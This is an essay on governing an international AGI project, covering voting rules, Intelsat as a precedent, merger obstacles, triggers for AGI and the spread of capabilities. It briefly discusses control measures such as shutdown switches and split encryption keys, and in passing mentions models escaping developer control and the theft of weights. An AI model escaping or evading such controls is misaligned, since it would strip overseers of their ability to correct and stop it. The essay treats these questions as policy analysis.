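The United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself unless non-founding countries held more than 11. At the start they might have none, so the rule about founders would be the only real limit on American power. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four could block it, such as the four chip countries or the other members of the Five Eyes.

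The draft treaty leaves this rule out, so the United States could make every major decision alone at first, including whether to admit new members whose votes would end its two-thirds majority. The omission may be an oversight, but it would remove the main protection for the other founders.

The list of major decisions also doesn't include pausing a training run. A general policy on scaling up would need two thirds of the votes, but if that policy didn't cover pauses, the United States could decide alone whether to pause. MacAskill considers the ability to slow down one of the main benefits of the project.

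### Stopping the host from taking over

Votes would mean little if the United States could seize the project once AGI existed. MacAskill therefore proposes putting half of the computing power in other founding countries and giving the leaders of all founding countries access to switches that can shut down the data centres. He thinks the United States might well refuse, and mentions a milder version in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

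In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests an off switch that no country could use alone. Each country would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the data centres would keep running only if enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the project.

The founders would also encrypt the weights so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which splits an encryption key among several people. The designer chooses a polynomial of degree 5 whose value at zero is the key, and gives each founder a different point on its curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and reveal the key, but five are compatible with every possible key.

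Splitting the key protects weights in storage, but chips normally need the decrypted weights to run a model. Half of the project's chips would be in the United States. If the American government copied the weights from them, it could run the model on the many American chips outside the project, which the other founders couldn't switch off. This plan would therefore also need the secure chips that Brundage wants to build first.

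### What happened to Intelsat

Intelsat is the best historical evidence that such an arrangement can work. In 1960 AT&T, which provided most American telephone service, told regulators that it planned to build a satellite network. The US government didn't want AT&T to have a monopoly, and thought AT&T's system would serve mainly rich countries. The government wanted a global network that would spread American influence in the developing world and give the US a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. In 1962, Congress created a new company, COMSAT, to build that network with other countries. Communications companies could own half of COMSAT's shares and the public could own the rest.

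Talks with a small group of allies took two years. The annex to the interim agreements of August 1964, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought's report on Intelsat puts the American share at 60.1%, but this is probably a slip, because the report also says that the United States could never lose its majority. New members could dilute the original shares by up to 17%, which would have reduced 61.0% to 50.6% but 60.1% to just under half.

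The agreements protected the smaller members better than the draft AGI treaty would. On 14 kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, so the United States always needed allies. If the members couldn't agree on certain matters within 60 days, a margin of 8.5 votes was enough. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

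Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, began in 1971 and stayed small.

New Intelsat agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%, took management away from COMSAT by 1979 and let members set up separate systems. Intelsat then faced domestic competitors in the 1970s, regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

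The United States also gradually stopped defending Intelsat's monopoly. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, President Reagan decided in 1984 that more competition would be in the national interest. A 1985 US rule still kept competing satellites off the public telephone network, and the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised it as protection for an obsolete monopoly. In 2000, according to Katkin, Congress required Intelsat to become a private company because so many private satellites and undersea cables were available by then. The privatisation began in July 2001.

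### How far the comparison holds for AI

European governments thought about threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get. Most American allies are in a similar position on AI today, because nearly all the leading developers outside China are American. The main difference from Intelsat is that Chinese companies trail the frontier by months and already offer their models worldwide, whereas the Soviet Union was behind in communications satellites and needed them mainly for domestic calls.

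American control of rockets also protected Intelsat. The *Johnson Directive* (1965) made it official policy to support a single global system and allowed the government to refuse to share space technology. In November 1968, J. D. O'Connell, who managed telecommunications policy in the President's office, pointed out that no other Intelsat member could set up a regional system without American launches. In a memo filed with O'Malley's *Memorandum for Mr. J. D. O'Connell* (1968), he advised against promising even Canada a launch without protections for Intelsat, because France would ask for the same.

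France and Germany designed their Symphonie satellites to compete with Intelsat, according to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*. They asked NASA to launch the two satellites, and NASA agreed only on condition that they weren't used commercially. It launched them in 1974 and 1975. The condition kept Symphonie out of the market, but it also gave Europe a reason to build its own rocket. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* credits the condition with starting the Ariane programme, which ministers from ten countries approved in July 1973.

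Advanced chips give the United States and its allies power over AI, much as rockets gave power over satellites. But a country without a rocket couldn't launch any satellites, whereas China already has many AI chips, makes more of its own and gets others through smuggling. The Ariane case also suggests that an embargo can encourage the competition it is meant to prevent. Brundage, who wants China to join the project eventually, thinks the Chinese chip industry could be much more competitive in several years, though he calls this speculative.

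There was also an economic case for a single satellite system. Satellites cost a great deal to build and launch but little to share with one more user, so many people thought competition was neither possible nor desirable, according to the Cato Institute. Training a frontier model also costs a lot before it has any users, but that hasn't been enough to create a monopoly, as several AI companies each pay for their own training runs.

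The Europeans accepted American control of Intelsat partly because they expected to have more bargaining power when the permanent agreements were negotiated, and they did. A promise to renegotiate later could be worth much less in an AGI project. If AGI gives its owner as much power as MacAskill fears, the United States might be far stronger after five years than at the start, and have little reason to give up votes.

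American allies start with more bargaining power than they had in the Intelsat talks of 1962 to 1964. The United States needed their consent then for ground stations and radio frequencies, but it could build the satellites itself. It can't currently make leading AI chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Forethought expects this to help allies get better terms, though it could also make the talks slower than Intelsat's.

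Intelsat could also leave military communications to separate, classified systems. Even so, American export rules made it hard for an international organisation to get technical information from military satellite programmes. The same AI model might write software, plan military operations and find weaknesses in enemy computers, so the founders would have to decide how each of them could use it. Brundage wants a civilian project but says he isn't sure how to handle military uses.

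### Why companies might refuse

In 1964, no company had a commercial satellite network to give up. AT&T had only planned one, and Congress could offer communications companies shares in COMSAT instead. NASA and the military had developed much of the technology, and the US government controlled every American launch. AI companies, by contrast, built their frontier models themselves and already have customers, competing products and investors who paid for a share of future profits. Merging these companies is much harder than founding an institution in a field with almost no existing companies.

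The companies would first have to agree on how much each is worth. Suppose five companies each think they have a 30% chance of winning the race to AGI. Together they expect 150% of the prize, so no division of it can give every company what it expects from staying separate. A merger could still make sense if it saved enough money or greatly reduced the danger, but the most confident companies, which the project would need most, would also be the hardest to persuade.

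Companies that are behind have a better reason to combine than the leaders do. MacAskill mentions Airbus, a joint venture through which France, Germany, Spain and Britain set out to compete with Boeing, partly to avoid an American monopoly. It later won most of the market for jet airliners. Airbus is an encouraging example for countries that want to challenge the leading AI companies together, but it doesn't show how to get those companies to merge.

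Shareholders could object even if the executives agreed. In MacAskill's project, companies may buy non-voting shares and receive profits, so investors in a leading AI company would exchange control of it for a passive stake. Bostrom points out that some AI companies have chosen private investors who share their vision, and that AI companies may have unusual commitments, such as promising to step aside and help a competing AGI project under certain conditions. Such a promise could make a merger easier, but the company might have a lot of freedom to decide when the conditions apply.

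Competition law is another obstacle. Authorities normally try to prevent all the leading companies in an industry from merging or coordinating their work. Brundage suspects his plan would need special permission, since American antitrust law has no exception for safety. Bostrom suggests the US government could agree not to enforce the law against a chosen company. But American permission wouldn't bind the European Union, which has its own powers over mergers. Germany and the Netherlands would be among the founders in MacAskill's proposal, but the EU itself wouldn't.

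Hiring the companies as contractors avoids a merger but still leaves open who owns their methods. Intelsat's contracts normally gave its members free use of inventions made with Intelsat's money. For inventions that a contractor already owned, Intelsat tried to secure a right to use them on fair and reasonable terms. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the project owns the work it pays for, but the draft doesn't cover what a contractor already owns, which in AI could include the methods, code and models that made the company worth hiring.

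### Compulsion and purchase

Governments might not need every company's consent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses the US Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence. The Act also lets the President control how companies distribute important materials, services and facilities. By taking most of the available computing power for its own project, the government could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without formally nationalising any company.

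That is a literal reading of the Act, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts. Even if it did, it would create an American project, and the United States would have to share control with its allies after taking the chips and contracts for itself. The government also can't easily force researchers to stay. MacAskill expects some of the best to be reluctant to join a government project, and thinks an international one would recruit them more easily.

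A less drastic form of control already exists in the defence industry. As Bostrom describes, the US government usually doesn't own the companies that make its weapons, but it is their main customer, decides who gets security clearances and places officials in their factories. It could use similar methods with a few AI contractors. But AI companies would be harder to control through purchases because they have many other customers, while arms companies get much of their income from the government.

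Bostrom prefers a project owned by shareholders. In one version of his model, a single company, "AGI Corp", sells shares to people and governments around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. It could then buy its competitors. It might be able to borrow from investors cheaply enough to afford this, because the government would support it and hinder other companies. The government could also license only AGI Corp to work on AGI, or force the other companies to merge with it.

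These methods would affect the price. If the project needed every leading company, the last one to sell could demand an enormous sum. A law that licensed only the project would reduce that bargaining power, but owners could then say that the government had taken their property by forcing them to accept whatever AGI Corp offered. Bostrom wants strong guarantees against expropriation so that foreign investors will trust the company, but it would be hard to give them while forcing its competitors to sell.

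He also argues that selling shares would distribute ownership more fairly than an American government project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and a project with several member governments could distribute ownership more equally than either option.

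### Pooling only pretraining

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single project with several competing ones. A commenter on the post suggested a compromise in which one project would do all the pretraining and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access to them. The project couldn't sell anything itself, so it couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or use huge profits for political lobbying.

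Companies might find pooled pretraining much easier to accept than a full merger, because they would keep their customers and brands and share a large cost that each now pays separately. If five companies spend equal amounts on pretraining, pooling the money could pay for a run five times larger at no extra cost, which is within the range MacAskill wants. The companies would still have to share their pretraining secrets and get permission from competition authorities, but they wouldn't have to agree on what their whole businesses were worth.

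However, much of the danger could remain outside the project. Later training can make a model much more capable, as it did between GPT-4o and o1. Companies that all received the same base model would have strong reasons to compete through reinforcement learning. The project would therefore also need to limit this later training, or let companies do it only on the project's own computers. Giving each company a copy of the weights would also increase the number of places they could be stolen from.

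The project itself might still become very powerful. Under the proposal, it could train AI agents to help with its own research, and a ban on selling products would not stop it from using those agents. Such agents are the kind of system most likely to start an intelligence explosion. The commenter wanted close monitoring of the project, but accepted that finding out whether anyone could reliably limit its power would take more work.

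## Deciding when a joint project should take over

Companies might accept a joint project more easily if it left them alone until AGI was close. Demis Hassabis described a version of this in a Davos interview quoted by New Savanna. He imagined the world's best researchers doing the "final steps" together, while philosophers, social scientists and economists helped work out what people want from the technology. He also said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

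A joint project can take over for the final steps only if someone recognises those steps before they happen. Hassabis's own forecasts show how hard that is. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he told an interviewer in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years. If the final steps take two years, the joint project would start between the end of 2028 and the end of 2033 under the first forecast, and between October 2026 and October 2027 under the second.

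### Too early or too late

Governments have little reason to act while AI still looks like an ordinary product. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that most policymakers were hard to convince for this reason. He concedes that the right policies would have been hard to design anyway, because AI's biggest effects had not yet appeared and nobody knew what form they would take.

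But if governments wait for those effects, the technology may already have spread. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly 4 to 8 months, so people may be able to download a model with a dangerous capability less than a year after a company first releases one. The first Intelsat talks took two years. To finish talks of that length before the capability spread, governments would have to start 16 to 20 months before that first release.

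Frequent releases make it harder to pick a moment for a joint project to take over. OpenAI releases its models in steps so that society can get used to each level of capability. Its head, Altman (2026), calls this strategy iterative deployment in *Our principles*. It probably helps people adapt, but it also means each model is only somewhat better than one they already know.

AI's abilities also develop unevenly. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so it can meet one definition of AGI years before another. If it had progressed more evenly, like a child going through school, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

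*AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI would not mark a sudden change in AI systems or their effects, so policymakers would have no reason to act on a company's announcement that it had built AGI. This may be right about the technology, but laws often set thresholds where nothing changes suddenly. People don't mature overnight at 18, yet a voting age of 18 works well because officials can easily check a date of birth. A trigger for a joint project could be just as arbitrary, as long as governments could check it and it came early enough.

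### Different definitions, different dates

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said it was too early to declare AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

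The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* sets out Legg's two definitions of AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. In September he was comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on 25 November he provisionally estimated a 65% chance that it would come before 2028.

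Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. His proposed "Einstein Test" is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Todd's test in *Do we already have AGI?* is whether you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. He thought AI clearly failed this test when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model.

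| What would count as AGI | When the joint project would start |
|---|---|
| Leading executives say that AGI is here | September 2026 |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Before 2028, with a 65% chance |
| Hassabis's AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg's full AGI | End of 2030 to end of 2033, if minimal AGI comes at the end of 2027 |
| Forethought's 2026 definition (all useful work, more cheaply than people) | No forecast |

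A treaty written to take effect "when AGI arrives", without defining AGI, could therefore take effect at any time over at least seven years. Even Hassabis and Legg, who founded the same company, define human-level AI differently enough that their definitions could be met several years apart.

The problem remains if a treaty uses a benchmark instead of a definition of AGI. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If the treaty took effect at a score of 90%, its members would have to agree on which set-up counted. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove a model is AGI.

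They would also have to agree on which models to test, because testing only released models could miss stronger internal ones. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed that a stronger internal model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

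Governments could also act on a forecast, before AGI exists. OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Two years would be about enough time for another negotiation like Intelsat's.

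The condition is hard to apply when several companies are close together. Suppose there is a 65% chance that someone builds minimal AGI within two years, and that OpenAI and two rivals are equally likely to be first. Each has about a 22% chance of being first, so neither rival passes 50% and OpenAI keeps competing. If the condition instead counts any success within two years, first or not, both rivals might pass 50% at once, because companies a few months apart will often succeed or fail together. OpenAI would then have to choose which one to help. It would also have to judge its rivals' chances, values and caution, and it would have an obvious interest in finding fault with them.

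It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but Desmarais (2026) observed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the principles Altman published on 26 April don't mention stepping aside. Altman writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. Unlike the Charter's promise, this could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead. But Altman gives no test for when such a period begins and doesn't promise that OpenAI will stop competing.

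### A committee that declares AGI

Forethought's draft treaty would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried something similar. Their 2019 partnership covered only pre-AGI technology, so a great deal of money came to depend on the definition of AGI. Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed it (Microsoft, 2025).

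The arrangement, which relied on an expert judgment, lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 the two companies, which had billions of dollars at stake, announced that the payments would instead continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, up to a total cap. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.

Governments would have even more at stake. In Forethought's draft treaty, the arrival of AGI starts a countdown of up to five years to a permanent agreement, in which the United States might lose some of its votes. The United States would therefore want a strict committee, while the other founders would want a more lenient one. The draft doesn't specify who would choose the experts, but their appointment isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably choose them alone with its 52% of the votes.

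A more careful committee would also take longer. Legg proposes giving a system a full set of typical human cognitive tasks. If it passed, teams with complete access would spend months looking for weaknesses, and it would count as minimal AGI only if they found none. This is a sensible way to avoid a false alarm, but if the search took six months and the company had already released the system, an open-weight model might catch up before the committee announced its result.

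### How to tell that AGI is one large project away

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) is about how anyone could tell that a huge engineering effort would be enough to build AGI. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into parts. By 1942 scientists did know, and more money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas call this later stage the "runway". They had in mind projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020.

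They suggested six signs that a field has reached the runway:

- Researchers have a clear list of problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
- They know how results depend on computing power, data and other resources.
- Progress depends more on money than on rare talent.
- Several approaches can go ahead at once.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Companies and governments behave as if the goal is within reach.

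Most of these signs look much stronger in 2026 than they did in 2020. Amodei points to more than a decade of evidence that capabilities grow predictably with computing power. Levin and Maas noted that doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of discoveries, but a company can now buy research labour more directly by running AI researchers on its chips. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

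In April, Hassabis named learning from new experience, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems, and nobody knows whether solving them would be enough to reach AGI. Feedback is quick for code and mathematics but slow for the largest training runs.

In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, which Levin and Maas took as evidence that the runway was still some way off. They expected that only a few rich governments could afford the final effort. But if MacAskill's projection of a $1 trillion training run by the end of the decade is right, companies are already on course to outspend such a project. A government that waits for the final effort to begin may find that companies have been working on it for years.

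These signs can also mislead. The American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what we would now call AGI, when the field was nowhere near ready. An international project that started that early could use up its members' money and patience long before either was needed.

Levin and Maas were most worried about what governments would do after recognising the runway. While AGI seems remote, a country gives up little by cooperating. Once its leaders believe they could build AGI in a few years, they have a reason to try alone, and they have to assume that their rivals are thinking the same. This could start a race even if no country wanted AGI in order to dominate the others. The evidence that convinced governments it was time for a joint project could therefore also make them less willing to share one, unless they had committed to it beforehand.

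### How much AI research AI does

A trigger could instead be based on how much AI contributes to building the next AI. This would track the main danger more closely than a general definition of AGI, because an intelligence explosion could begin while AI was still worse than people at many other jobs.

Anthropic published a prototype of such a measure on 17 September 2026. It uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* dates the 1% figure to March rather than February.

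Suppose a treaty started the joint project when AI led a certain share of the research. The table extrapolates in two simple ways from shares of 1% in February and 26% in August. It also shows how much faster research would go if AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed.

| Share that AI leads | Date if the share grows in a straight line | Date if it follows an S-shaped curve | Speed-up |
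|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | August 2026 | August 2026 | 1.35 times |
| 50% | February 2027 | October 2026 | 2 times |
| 90% | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | 10 times |

These figures are only illustrations, because two data points can't show which curve is right and AI also speeds up work that people lead. But they suggest that the percentage could be a poor warning. At 26% the direct effect is modest, so governments might feel no urgency, yet on the S-shaped curve they would have about five months before the percentage reached 90%.

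Anthropic also produced the estimate itself, from internal records such as Slack messages. If 50% meant handing control to governments, a company would have a strong reason to report 49%. It could do this without lying by changing how it divides the work into tasks or weights them. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That would help, but a trigger for the whole field would require similar access to every leading developer, including Chinese ones.

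### A convention before the project

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal in which crossing the threshold would start talks instead of a joint project. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed the threshold, and would invite other countries to draft treaties. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates. The treaties would cover issues such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds, and could include an agreement to continue AI development together.

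The threshold would mark the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would decide when it had been reached, using technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic statistics. Economic statistics seem the least useful, because they come out late and AI research could speed up long before the wider economy did. There would also be fights over who sits on the panel, as there would be for a committee that declares AGI.

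A false alarm would do much less harm, though. It would delay frontier work by a month, whereas a premature joint project could force companies to merge unnecessarily. The United States could also pause without losing its lead, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months. American companies are much closer to one another, but they would all stop at the same time.

One month seems far too short for the talks. The Intelsat negotiators needed two years for a single industry, and few legislatures could approve a set of treaties before the companies went back to work. Forethought replies that delegates could extend the convention, and that a planned date would encourage governments and think tanks to do much of the drafting beforehand. The convention would help only if takeoff lasts months or a few years. It might begin too late for a takeoff that took weeks, and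 ordinary politics could probably handle one that took decades.

A commenter on the proposal raised the possibility that no intelligence explosion ever comes. Governments might then wait for the convention while smaller dangers built up. Some countries might also promise large concessions because they never expected to have to make them, then abandon those promises once the threshold came close. OpenAI's experience is a warning about such promises. By 2019, when AGI seemed distant, it had agreed to both the Charter's promise and the Microsoft clause. In April 2026, it left the Charter's promise out of its new principles and gave up the Microsoft clause a day later.

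### Planning for an unknown crisis

Forethought wants someone to design the best version of an international project now, in case an event suddenly changes political opinion and leaders act quickly. Those leaders would probably use whatever plan was available, and a bad voting rule or a missing safeguard could be hard to fix later.

Opinion can change quickly, as it did in September 2026. Public concern rose after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Within days, Amodei and Altman both called for slower development, but Amodei wanted government regulation, while Altman argued that companies could pace AI safely themselves. President Trump rejected new rules and called the fears a hoax. If he had been persuaded, his government would have had little time to compare several incompatible ideas and choose one.

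A plan prepared in advance could still be wrong for the crisis that occurs. If a terrorist used a downloaded model to create a pathogen, governments would need vaccines and laboratory controls, and a new AGI project would do little about the copies of the model already in circulation. If a model escaped its developer's control, halting development would make more sense than building a stronger model together. If China suddenly took the lead, American leaders would want to move fast and might reject a project designed to move slowly.

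Plans also go out of date. The limit proposed in 2023 for the Multinational AGI Consortium would probably have been too loose by 2026 because of rising efficiency, and Forethought has already narrowed its proposed ban on frontier training.

It therefore makes sense to start with measures that would be useful in many crises, such as a register of large chip clusters, evaluators inside the companies and legal power to order a pause. The list of founding members and the exact compute threshold can wait longer. Amodei says that safety advocates have similarly favoured measures that keep options open and allow a fast reaction later, including transparency laws and export controls on chips, but that these are not enough. A government with good information and the power to order a pause could stop the companies for a while, but it would need other governments' agreement before a joint project could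 replace them.

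## Open-weight models, copying and theft

Companies will keep releasing models while governments negotiate over a joint project, and some of those models will stay in circulation whatever the governments decide. Capabilities can spread beyond a developer when it publishes a model's weights, when a competitor trains on the model's answers, or when a thief copies the weights. An exclusive project could stop or slow some of this spread, but it could reverse almost none of it.

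### How capability gets out

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the whole model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the effect as immediate and irreversible. An exclusive project could keep its own weights private, and its members could forbid their companies to publish new frontier models, but neither step would affect copies that other people already have.

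Distillation can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a "teacher" model to a "student" with little loss of performance. Companies often distill their own models. Google used its large Gemini models to train its small Gemma models, according to @IT, a Japanese technology site. A competitor without permission has to collect the teacher's answers through ordinary accounts. The project could prevent this by giving outsiders no access, but then they would get few of the benefits its members had promised to share. If it offered access, it could slow distillation by watching for suspicious accounts, but not stop it. OpenAI told Congress in February that it had tried to block the practice, but Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's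 DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that the problem continued.

A thief who takes the weights has the complete model. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, governments and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal them. Employees can also take valuable secrets without the weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A single project would have fewer sites to guard than several companies do, but its weights would be a more valuable target, and placing chips in several founding countries would add sites. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so the project would have a rival but the public wouldn't get access to the model.

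| Route | What gets out | What an exclusive project could do | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The whole model, to everyone | Stop new publication by its members | No |
| Distillation | Part of the model's ability | Stop it by refusing outside access, or slow it by monitoring | No |
| Stolen weights | The whole model, to the thief | Slow it with better security | Rarely, and the project may not notice |

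### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Even if nobody published, copied or stole anything, other developers would eventually train similar models. Pilz and colleagues explain why using two functions. A developer spends *i* dollars on a training run. The price of chips determines how many operations this buys, *b* = *h*(*i*), and algorithmic efficiency determines the performance those operations produce, *p* = *a*(*b*). Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys better performance each year.

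This has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Training a system to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that developers who keep spending large amounts get better models than before. The leaders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and others reach them later.

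Some numbers show how both can happen at once. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a fixed capability becomes about 4.2 times cheaper each year. Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to reach today, about the highest reported cost of GPT-4:

| Budget for one training run | When the developer can reach the capability |
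|---|---|
| $100 million | Today |
| $5 million | In about 2 years |
| $300,000 | In about 4 years |

By the time the smallest developer reaches the leader's starting level, a leader that still spends $100 million can use 324 times its original effective compute. Its advantage may be larger, because leaders have raised their budgets quickly and stopped publishing their methods. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, less than a twentieth of the figure for GPT-4.

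The leader's advantage can also disappear if performance reaches a ceiling. Systems that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little room for improvement. Whether hacking has a similar ceiling matters a lot for defence. If a leader's model could find nearly every serious flaw in a program, defenders could fix those flaws and leave later attackers little to find.

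Small developers wait four years in this model, but they don't have to if somebody publishes the weights, since open-weight models trail the frontier by only 4 to 8 months.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, society knows what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

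Toner thinks preparation is a better answer to misuse than trying to keep dangerous models scarce permanently. A government can follow the frontier by watching the largest chip clusters, but to prevent a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year as the capability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

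Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks good uses. They want governments to reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

Toner still supports delaying open releases to give defenders more time. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because the buffer can then begin before a capability appears. She limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control. This limit is important because loss of control is one of the main reasons for an exclusive project.

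### Using a lead of 4 to 7 months

Suppose a joint project finds that its newest model can break into most corporate networks, and expects others to have a similar model in 4 to 7 months, which is AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability. The project could start by restricting the model, warning governments and giving trusted security teams access. It could then use the model to search operating systems, browsers and industrial software for flaws, and help the software's owners fix them. Toner also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

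Finding flaws might take less time than fixing them and installing the fixes. In a hypothetical example, the model finds 1,200 serious flaws in the first month, software companies then start fixing them, and users take two months to install each fix.

| Fixes written each month | Installed after 4 months | Installed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 of 1,200 | 800 of 1,200 |
| 400 | 400 of 1,200 | All 1,200 |

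In this example, three more months make a bigger difference than doubling the speed of repairs. Only the fixes written in the second month are in use after four months, so a project that spent the first weeks deciding whom to tell would waste much of the buffer. Hospitals and power companies may take far longer than two months to update their machines.

The project might have more time if it found the capability before release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and SemiAnalysis estimates a delay of 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If followers took 4 to 7 months to catch up after a public release, a 114-day delay would lengthen the buffer to about 8 to 11 months. But followers also make progress independently, so the buffer might grow by less than the full delay.

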